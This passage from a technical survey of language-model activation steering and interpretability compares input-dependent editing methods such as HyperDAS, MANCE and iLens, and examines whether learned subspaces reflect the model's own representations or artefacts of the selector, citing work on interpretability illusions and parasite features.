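A method can score well on steering while damaging abilities that the test doesn't measure. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerScope, an evaluation suite that looks for such damage. The paper compares 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma-2 and tracks eleven kinds of side effect, including losses in fluency, knowledge and mathematics, and changes in bias and refusals. No method that edits hidden states produced stronger expression of the target concept than a well-written prompt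 without also causing more side effects on average. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally increased as the concept was expressed more strongly.

SteerScope also tests whether steering works in other languages. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B, first in English and then averaged over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The first three measures are changes on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column is the share of the overall English improvement that remains in the other languages. A-PSR applies a learned direction in every layer and uses a gate to vary its strength from token to token.

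| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 100% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.40 | 66% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 / 1.09 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.04 / 0.10 | 79% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 | 57% |

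In English, HyperSteer expresses the concept more strongly than the fixed directions of ReFT-r1, damages fluency less, and reduces relevance by about the same amount. In the other languages, it expresses the concept as strongly as in English, but its loss of relevance doubles and its loss of fluency nearly triples. ReFT-r1 also gets worse, but by less. A plausible explanation is that the hypernetwork receives hidden states unlike those it was trained on and produces a poorly fitting vector.

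An edit that depends on the input isn't necessarily fragile, since A-PSR keeps 92% of its improvement. A-PSR varies only the edit's strength, which leaves less room for error, but it also edits every layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gating. Yang and colleagues trained the methods on 500 concepts, compared with 16,000 in the original HyperSteer experiments, and training on more might reduce the side effects.

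### Using the geometry of the hidden state

The remaining methods derive the edit partly from the position of the hidden state. An early example is *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (Pham and Nguyen, 2024), which uses a Householder reflection as HyperDAS does, but reflects the hidden state instead of the subspace. Pham and Nguyen observed that the hidden states in a layer have roughly the same length. Adding a large steering vector changes that length and can produce gibberish, so they looked for an edit that preserves it.

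They first train a linear classifier to separate the hidden states of truthful answers from those of untruthful ones. The classifier's weight vector defines a mirror, and there is one mirror per layer for all inputs. If the classifier labels a state $a$ as untruthful, the method reflects it to $\dot a$. A small network then predicts how far to turn the original state, and the edit rotates $a$ by this angle $\gamma_1$ in the plane that contains $a$ and $\dot a$:

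$$a_{\text{new}} = \cos(\gamma_1)\, a + \sin(\gamma_1)\, a_\perp,$$

where $a_\perp$ is the vector in that plane that has the same length as $a$, is at right angles to it and points towards the side of $\dot a$.

For example, if the mirror reverses the first coordinate, $a = (-3, 4)$ becomes $\dot a = (3, 4)$, about 74 degrees away. Rotating $a$ halfway toward $\dot a$ gives $(0, 5)$. The length is still 5, but the second coordinate has grown from 4 to 5 even though the classifier doesn't use it. Preserving length thus conflicts with the rule that an intervention should leave everything outside its subspace unchanged.

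On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, the full method raised the accuracy of Llama2-7B-Chat from 29.6% to 51.8%. A fixed steering vector reached 33.7%, and the reflection without the predicted angle reached only 30.1%, so the angle fitted to each state accounts for nearly all the gain. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, however, the full method improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

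*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) fits the direction as well as the size of the edit to each hidden state. It is designed to erase a concept so that a classifier can no longer recover it from the hidden states. *MANCE* assumes that natural hidden states lie near a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and that edits along this surface do less damage to other concepts. Each round edits a state $h$ in three steps.

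1. It finds the natural hidden states nearest to $h$ and computes the main directions in which they vary. These directions approximate the surface around $h$.
2. It trains a non-linear classifier for the concept and takes the gradient of its prediction at $h$, which is the direction that changes the prediction fastest. It keeps only the part of the gradient along the surface, gives more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more, and scales the result to a unit vector $\hat u$.
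3. It changes the component of $h$ along that vector:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \lambda\,(\hat u^\top h)\,\hat u.$$

This is the general edit with a rank-1 subspace, $R = \hat u^\top$, the value $z = 0$ and the strength $\alpha = \lambda$. MANCE uses the largest $\lambda$, up to a preset maximum, that keeps the change within a set fraction of the distance to the neighbours. Setting $\lambda = 1$ would remove the component exactly, but $\lambda$ averaged about 29 in the language experiments, so a typical edit moves the component far past zero. The method repeats these steps over many rounds, retraining the classifier every eighth round.

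Avitan and colleagues tested 13 language models on three concepts, 39 settings in all. They measured how far a new classifier could still beat guessing on the erased concept, while allowing accuracy on a control concept to fall by at most 3 points. After two fixed edits, the classifier was 8.9 points above guessing on average. Adding MANCE's local steps reduced this to 0.0. The averages exclude settings where control accuracy fell by more than the limit, leaving 38 and 37 settings respectively.

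Avitan and colleagues also ran a version that follows the classifier's full gradient instead of staying on the surface. It left 9.8 points and kept within the damage limit in only 30 settings. This supports the idea that local geometry matters, but the full-gradient version also uses the same step size for every state, while MANCE chooses one per state, so step size could also explain some of the difference. They evaluate both erasure and damage with classifiers, and a classifier may miss a concept that the model can still use, or detect one that the model does not use.

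With iLens, no training is necessary. Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *iLens*, compute each edit from the model's own later layers. Suppose a researcher wants a hidden state to express the word "France". The method passes the state through the remaining layers while blocking attention to earlier tokens, so what those layers compute about the context has to come from this state. It then computes the log-odds of "France" as the next token, $S(h)$, and the gradient $g$ of that score with respect to the state. The edit is approximately the smallest one that would bring the score to a target $S^*$ if the score were linear:

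$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \frac{S^* - S(h)}{\|g\|^2 + \epsilon}\; g,$$

where $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ prevents division by zero.

To inject a word, the method sets the target probability to 99%, which corresponds to a score of $S^* = \ln 99 \approx 4.6$. If the current score is $-5$ and the gradient is $(3,0,4)$, the state must move by $9.6/25$ times the gradient, or about $(1.15, 0, 1.54)$. To replace "Austria" with "France", the method first lowers "Austria" towards 1% and then raises "France". It then puts the edited state back into the ordinary model, with attention restored, and measures the effect on the output.

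The gradient, and so the direction of the edit, depends on the state and the tokens that follow. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that, in tests on text and images, these edits shifted the models' predictions towards the injected concept more than baseline methods did. Their score measures the rise in the new concept and the fall in the old one. It doesn't measure changes to unrelated attributes, so an edit that changed Vienna's language along with its country could still get a perfect score.

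### What each method needs

Only HyperDAS takes its new value from a counterfactual prompt. The others are easier to use because they need only the prompt the model is answering, but they may write values that the model never produces by itself. The tests of locality, meaning how much an edit leaves unchanged, vary too much to rank the methods.

| Method | What varies with the input | What it must read | Counterfactual prompt? | How its locality was tested |
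|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperDAS | subspace and token positions | description and hidden states of both prompts | yes | other attributes of the same entity |
| LoReFT | value written | hidden state | no | SteerScope's side effects |
| CS-ReFT | which of four edits to apply, in principle | first token | no | no test |
| RILKE | which stored edit to apply | hidden state at the last token | no | unrelated queries and MMLU |
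| DSCA | mixture of stored edits, and gates | image and combined vectors | no | unrelated questions |
| Grft | strength | hidden state | no | documents that call for no edit |
| HyperSteer | added vector | description and, in two versions, the prompt or its hidden states | no | SteerScope's side effects |
| Householder Pseudo-Rotation | whether to edit, and the angle | hidden state | no | main results cover only the target behaviour |
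| MANCE | direction and step size | hidden state, its neighbours and a classifier | no | classifiers for control concepts |
| iLens | added vector | hidden state, later tokens, target word and the model's later layers | no | main score covers only the old and new concepts |

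## Does the chosen subspace show what the model uses, or does the selector do the work?

When HyperDAS changes the model's output from "Austria" to "France", the model may represent the country along the chosen directions, or the selector may have learned which change to the activations produces "France". Most research on this ambiguity concerns fixed subspaces, so we have to work out how far each finding applies to a selector.

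### A shortcut through the Iso test

In one Iso test, the base prompt is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of", the counterfactual prompt is "I love Paris", and the description names the latitude of a city. The edit should swap the latitude and leave the country unchanged, so the answer should stay "Austria". But a selector with access to the base prompt can skip the edit whenever that prompt concerns a different attribute from the description. It then passes every Iso test without separating any attributes, and nothing limits how much it swaps on the Cause tests. Sun and colleagues found that HyperDAS learns this shortcut unless something prevents it.

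The safeguard is the attention mask on the base prompt, which hides later tokens from HyperDAS and stops it from editing them. In the example, HyperDAS receives only the words up to "is a city in the". Later words can't affect earlier states in Llama, so the visible states contain no information about the hidden words.

The visible words may still indicate which attribute the question is about. For example, "People in Vienna" suggests a question about language more than one about longitude. A selector could learn such associations and skip the edit when the question probably concerns another attribute. Sun and colleagues don't report how well the visible words predict the attribute.

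A researcher could rule this out with base prompts that differ only in the part hidden from HyperDAS, such as "Vienna is a city in the country of" and "Vienna is a city in the timezone of". HyperDAS would then receive the same input for both prompts and have to make the same edit. It could pass both tests only if that edit changed one attribute and left the other unchanged.

The mask covers only the base prompt, so HyperDAS still reads the description and the whole counterfactual prompt at every layer of the target model. The states at "Paris" and the word "country" together are probably enough to determine "France", the correct answer in the Cause test.

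### How much freedom the selector has

The swap formula limits what a selector can do with this information. The argument in this subsection is derived from that formula, not from experiments.

Let $D = h' - h$ be the difference between the counterfactual and base states, and let $P = R^\top R$ be the projection onto the intervention subspace. The edit is $e = PD$. What the edit leaves behind, $D - e$, is at right angles to $e$, so $e^\top D = \|e\|^2$ and

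$$\left\|e - \tfrac{1}{2}D\right\|^2 = \|e\|^2 - e^\top D + \tfrac{1}{4}\|D\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\|D\|^2.$$

Every subspace edit, whatever its rank, therefore lies on the sphere that has $D$ as its diameter, with no edit at one end of the diameter and the full swap at the other. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses the same fact in a proof. Conversely, for any other point $e$ on the sphere, a swap along the single direction $e$ produces exactly that edit. Adding directions at right angles to both $e$ and $D$ raises the rank without changing the edit.

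In the earlier example with $D = (2,1,2)$, the sphere is centred at $(1, 0.5, 1)$ and has radius 1.5. The subspace of the first two axes gives the edit $(2,1,0)$, which is 1.5 from the centre.

A fixed subspace picks one point on each pair's sphere, and changing the subspace moves all these points together. An unrestricted selector can pick any point for each pair separately. In a 4096-dimensional space, each sphere has 4095 dimensions, so picking points separately for just 125 pairs gives more degrees of freedom than the 507,904 parameters of a fixed rank-128 subspace. Sun and colleagues trained on 84,399 examples for cities alone.

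For one pair of hidden states, a single reflection can make every edit that a subspace can. It becomes restrictive when the same $v$ is used for several differences at once. If HyperDAS edits two tokens, their spheres have 8190 dimensions in total, but $v$ has only 4095 degrees of freedom. The network also computes $v$ from its inputs with one set of weights, so it can't set every point independently.

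The sphere also extends at right angles to $D$. If $s$ is a direction of length 1 at right angles to $D$, then $\frac{1}{2}D + \frac{1}{2}\|D\|\,s$ is a point on the sphere. A selector can therefore move the state along any such $s$ by up to half the length of $D$. The two states have the same value along $s$, so this part of the edit doesn't come from the counterfactual prompt.

Passing both of RAVEL's tests on one pair of cities is therefore weak evidence. Let $g$ be the gradient of the score for "France" over "Austria", and suppose the edit must leave the answers about five other attributes alone. To first order, meaning for small changes, the edit must be at right angles to five more gradients. Let $Q$ be the projection that removes those five directions. The remaining edits form a smaller sphere with diameter $QD$, and the largest effect on the country that any of them has is

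$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left((Qg)^\top QD + \|Qg\|\,\|QD\|\right).$$

This is positive except in special cases, such as when $Qg$ and $QD$ point in exactly opposite directions. So nearly every pair has some edit that favours "France" and spares the other five attributes, whether or not the model has a subspace for countries. The edit may be too weak to change the answer. A free selector can choose different directions for each pair, but a good fixed subspace has to work for thousands of pairs with the same directions.

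### The dispute over dormant directions

In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues gave an early warning about such sideways pushes for fixed directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz analyse the Makelov team's toy network, which stores an input $x$ as the state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The third coordinate carries the input to the output. The output does not depend on the first coordinate. The second is dormant, meaning that the output depends on it but no input changes it.

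Suppose the base input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 3, so the states are $(1,0,1)$ and $(3,0,3)$. A swap along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(2,1,1)$, and the output is 3, as intended. But the swap leaves the third coordinate unchanged and instead uses the difference in the ignored first coordinate to activate the dormant second one. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

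They also found the pattern in a language model that has to choose the correct one of two names. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, patching a direction in a feed-forward block reduced the score difference between the names by 46.7%, although patching the block's entire output didn't reduce it at all. Makelov and colleagues considered the residual stream less prone to illusions, which is mildly reassuring because HyperDAS edits the residual stream.

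Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using directions the output ignores doesn't make an edit unfaithful. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that a model's real representation of a feature need not be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore. In the toy network, the inputs do move the state along $(1,0,1)$, but 90% of that direction's squared length lies in directions that have no effect on the output, so a rule against ignored directions would reject the correct direction too. Wu and colleagues would also read a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure in the network.

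The reply shows that geometry alone can't identify an illusion, but it doesn't show that the model uses the dormant coordinate in normal runs, and the toy network never does. Makelov and colleagues have the stronger case if the aim is to explain normal behaviour, though the dormant pathway is a real finding about what the network could do.

Choosing directions for each input should make these illusions easier to produce. A fixed direction has to combine an ignored part and a dormant part in a way that works on every pair, while a selector can use a different combination for each pair.

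### When a part has more effect than the whole

An ordinary training objective may favour sideways pushes even when the network isn't built to contain a dormant direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared learned directions with whole-state patching, which shows how much of an effect passes through a given site. They measured effects by the log odds of the counterfactual answer over the original, scaled so that 1 is the effect of replacing the whole input.

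In the last hidden state before the output, patching the whole state has an effect of exactly 1. Patching only a rank-1 DAS direction, trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, had a larger effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The fourteen models had between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, and the median effect in each was between 1.64 and 3.00.

The geometry of the sphere explains how this can happen. To first order, the largest effect that any subspace edit can have on one pair is

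$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(g^\top D + \|g\|\,\|D\|\right),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the log odds. The whole state has the effect $g^\top D$, which is smaller unless $g$ and $D$ point the same way. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding a higher probability for the counterfactual answer, so training favours directions between the two. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the average change in state and the direction that affects the output was 79.7 degrees. At that angle, the formula allows an effect 3.3 times that of the whole state.

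When Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced cross-entropy with a squared error that targets the effect of the whole input, the trained directions came within a median of 3.0% of the target. This is strong evidence that most of the excess comes from the training objective.

Earlier in the network, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites in the six smallest models. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", where the edit should change the model's verdict from "great" to "terrible". For whole-state patching, the table gives the effect of the site alone or what the site adds to one other part of the same layer, whichever was larger in training. Freezing attention means keeping the attention weights of the unedited run after the edit.

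| Site | Whole state | DAS direction | DAS direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Last state before the output | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

By layer 10, the model passes on little of the sentiment through "cherished", but editing along the learned direction has a large effect there. Nearly all of that effect disappears when attention is frozen, so the edit probably works by making later tokens attend to "cherished" more than they normally would.

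DAS also had an effect at 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had no significant effect. Most of these DAS effects were tiny, with a median of 0.04. Exaggerated effects at sites the network uses are therefore a bigger concern than large effects at sites it doesn't use.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only fixed subspaces, but training a selector with cross-entropy can also reward exaggerated effects, and the selector has more freedom to produce them. Suppose two pairs both have $D = (1,0)$, with gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Intervening on the whole state has an effect of 1 on each pair. No fixed direction has an average effect above 1, because whatever it gains on one pair it loses on the other. A selector can tilt the direction by 22.5 degrees, upwards for one pair and downwards for the other, and get an effect of 1.21 on both. In general, making the best choice for each pair does at least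 as well on average as using the best single choice for all pairs. The Iso half of HyperDAS's training discourages changes to other attributes, but it doesn't penalise an exaggerated change to the targeted one.

### Joining two unrelated directions

A sideways push can also connect a concept to an unrelated output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates the inputs by some property and another that steers the output, but the model doesn't have to connect the two.

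They tested the absurd rule that a verb should be singular after a man and plural after a woman. "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Pythia-1b doesn't follow this rule, but they still learned an alignment map under which swapping the subject's gender reliably changed the number of the verb.

The map was slightly more flexible than the rotation in DAS. After the rotation, it applied an invertible linear transformation to two of the coordinates, and the swap replaced one of the resulting coordinates. Such a swap has the form

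$$h_{\text{new}} = h + u\,(a^\top D), \qquad a^\top u = 1,$$

where $a$ is the direction it reads along and $u$ is the direction it writes along. If gender is on axis 1 and verb number is on axis 2, then $a = (1,0)$ and $u = (1,5)$ turn a gender difference of 2 into a push of 10 on verb number. In an ordinary subspace swap of rank 1, the two directions are the same, and the sphere limits the push to 1. This fits the results, in which pure rotations had some effect but a weaker and less consistent one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can produce parasite features too, under stricter conditions.

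They also tested a more plausible feature, the carried 1 in two-digit addition, on Llama-3.1-8B. Rotations could not find this variable reliably, but the more flexible map could control it. Removing the two dimensions the map had found lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needs them. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use them, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

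A plot of the two dimensions supports the same conclusion. For both parasite features, the property of the input varied along one diagonal and the edit's effect on the output varied along the other. But for the real rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs.

HyperDAS uses the same $R$ to read and to write, which is a useful safeguard because it keeps the edits on the sphere. Using separate matrices for the two prompts would help if the model encodes the country differently for Vienna and Lagos, but the edit would lose this safeguard.

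In another respect, a selector needs less than a fixed map does. A fixed map relies on a direction in the hidden state that separates men from women. A selector can use its own network to identify the gender from the prompts, then choose a subspace that steers the verb the required way. It needs only a direction that steers the verb and a large enough difference between the two states. So even if a selector had scored well on the carried 1, that score alone would not have shown where the model represents it.

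### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the alignment map, interchange interventions can match any algorithm to any network. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always have different hidden states.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
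- The network has room to compute the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The conditions allow something like a lookup table. Every input has its own hidden state, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the inputs and make each swap produce a state with the required output. A linear map may miss concepts that the model represents nonlinearly, but an unrestricted map will find any concept, whether or not the model uses it.

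In experiments where the task was to name the right one of two people, maps built from small invertible neural networks reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. The theorem doesn't cover those models, so the problem is wider than the theorem's conditions suggest. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on a fully trained model, and otherwise their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability.

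HyperDAS falls between these cases. Each of its edits is linear, but its rule for choosing the edit is a deep nonlinear function of two prompts. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because it concerns a single map of one hidden state. HyperDAS also can't write arbitrary states, so an edit can work only if some point on the sphere produces the answer. But the selector could still act as a lookup table, because if it can identify both prompts, it can learn a separate edit for each pair. Limiting each edit to a linear subspace therefore doesn't make the whole method as restricted as DAS. How well a selector would do on a random network is an open question that an experiment could answer.

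Testing on unseen examples gives some protection against mistaking what the selector has learned for what the model uses. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained and tested on different sets of names, the nonlinear map had low accuracy on the new names. Most of the cities in HyperDAS's test also appear in its training data, so a selector that had learned what to do for each city could still score well.

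### Edits outside the model's normal range

Even a swap along the right directions can create a state that the model never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If natural states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They also tested three kinds of intervention on real models, including Boundless DAS, and in each case the edited states differed more from natural states than natural states differed from one another.

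Such a shift is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but it can also switch on parts of the network that are otherwise inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. The third unit is inactive for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B inputs changes the answer to A, but only because the third unit switches on. The new answer is what the hypothesis predicts, even though the circuit never arrives at class A this way on natural inputs.

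An extra loss reduced the problem by pulling each edited state towards the average of natural states with the desired values. With Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this loss brought the edited states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In synthetic data, directions trained with this loss alone also transferred better to classes not used in training.

The loss would be hard to apply to some RAVEL attributes. For example, changing Vienna's country to France while keeping its language as German would require natural states for German-speaking cities in France, and there are hardly any.

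Grant and colleagues studied edits with fixed directions. Choosing the directions separately for each input could make the problem better or worse. In the earlier example with the seasons on a circle, a rank-1 swap along a fixed axis landed in the centre. A selector could instead use the line from winter to spring and land exactly on spring, but it could equally land on a point on the sphere that is far from any natural state. HyperDAS's losses reward the right answer and sparse token choices, so they don't favour the natural state.

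### Checks on a trained selector

Training HyperDAS on a copy of Llama3-8B with random weights would show how much the selector can achieve alone. The random model has no facts about cities, so the labels would still be the trained model's answers. Even DAS can find some effects in untrained networks, so MDAS should get the same test. If HyperDAS scored far higher than MDAS on the random model, part of its lead on the trained model would probably come from the selector.

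To test an individual edit, a researcher can patch the whole state at the tokens HyperDAS chose and compare the change in log odds with the change from the HyperDAS edit. This works only on Cause examples, because whole-state patching is supposed to fail on Iso examples. The comparison has to use log odds because the Cause score treats two edits that both produce "France" as equal, even if one has three times the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz also recommend freezing attention, and their procedure takes at most five patched runs per pair. Because the comparison measures only the size of an effect, it would miss the illusory direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network, which has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

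Removing the chosen directions tests whether the model needs them. For each prompt, the researcher deletes the part of the hidden state that lies in the subspace HyperDAS picked for "country", then asks the model for the country. If the model still answers correctly, and does no worse than when 128 random directions are removed, the subspace probably lets the researcher control the answer but isn't where the model represents the country.

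Held-out data should include new cities and new concepts as well as new prompts. Testing on new cities would reveal whether the selector has learned a separate edit for each training city, but it would not reveal an exaggerated effect, because the same sideways push can work on every city. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests on RAVEL's held-out prompts, DAS still exceeded whole-state patching in 223 of the 224 cases where some single direction could do so. Results on new concepts are harder to interpret. HyperDAS might fail on "the population of a city" because it has seen too few descriptions. Success wouldn't show that it had located the concept either, since HyperSteer can steer towards new concepts without locating them.

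A selector without access to the prompts cannot fit the subspace to each pair. HyperDAS without cross-attention works this way, and it kept most of the full method's score on cities. A milder restriction would let the selector read only the layers up to the edit. It could still adapt to how the model has represented Vienna so far, but it could not read the answer about Paris from later layers. If the score held up, that would be much stronger evidence that the adaptation reflects the model's own representation.
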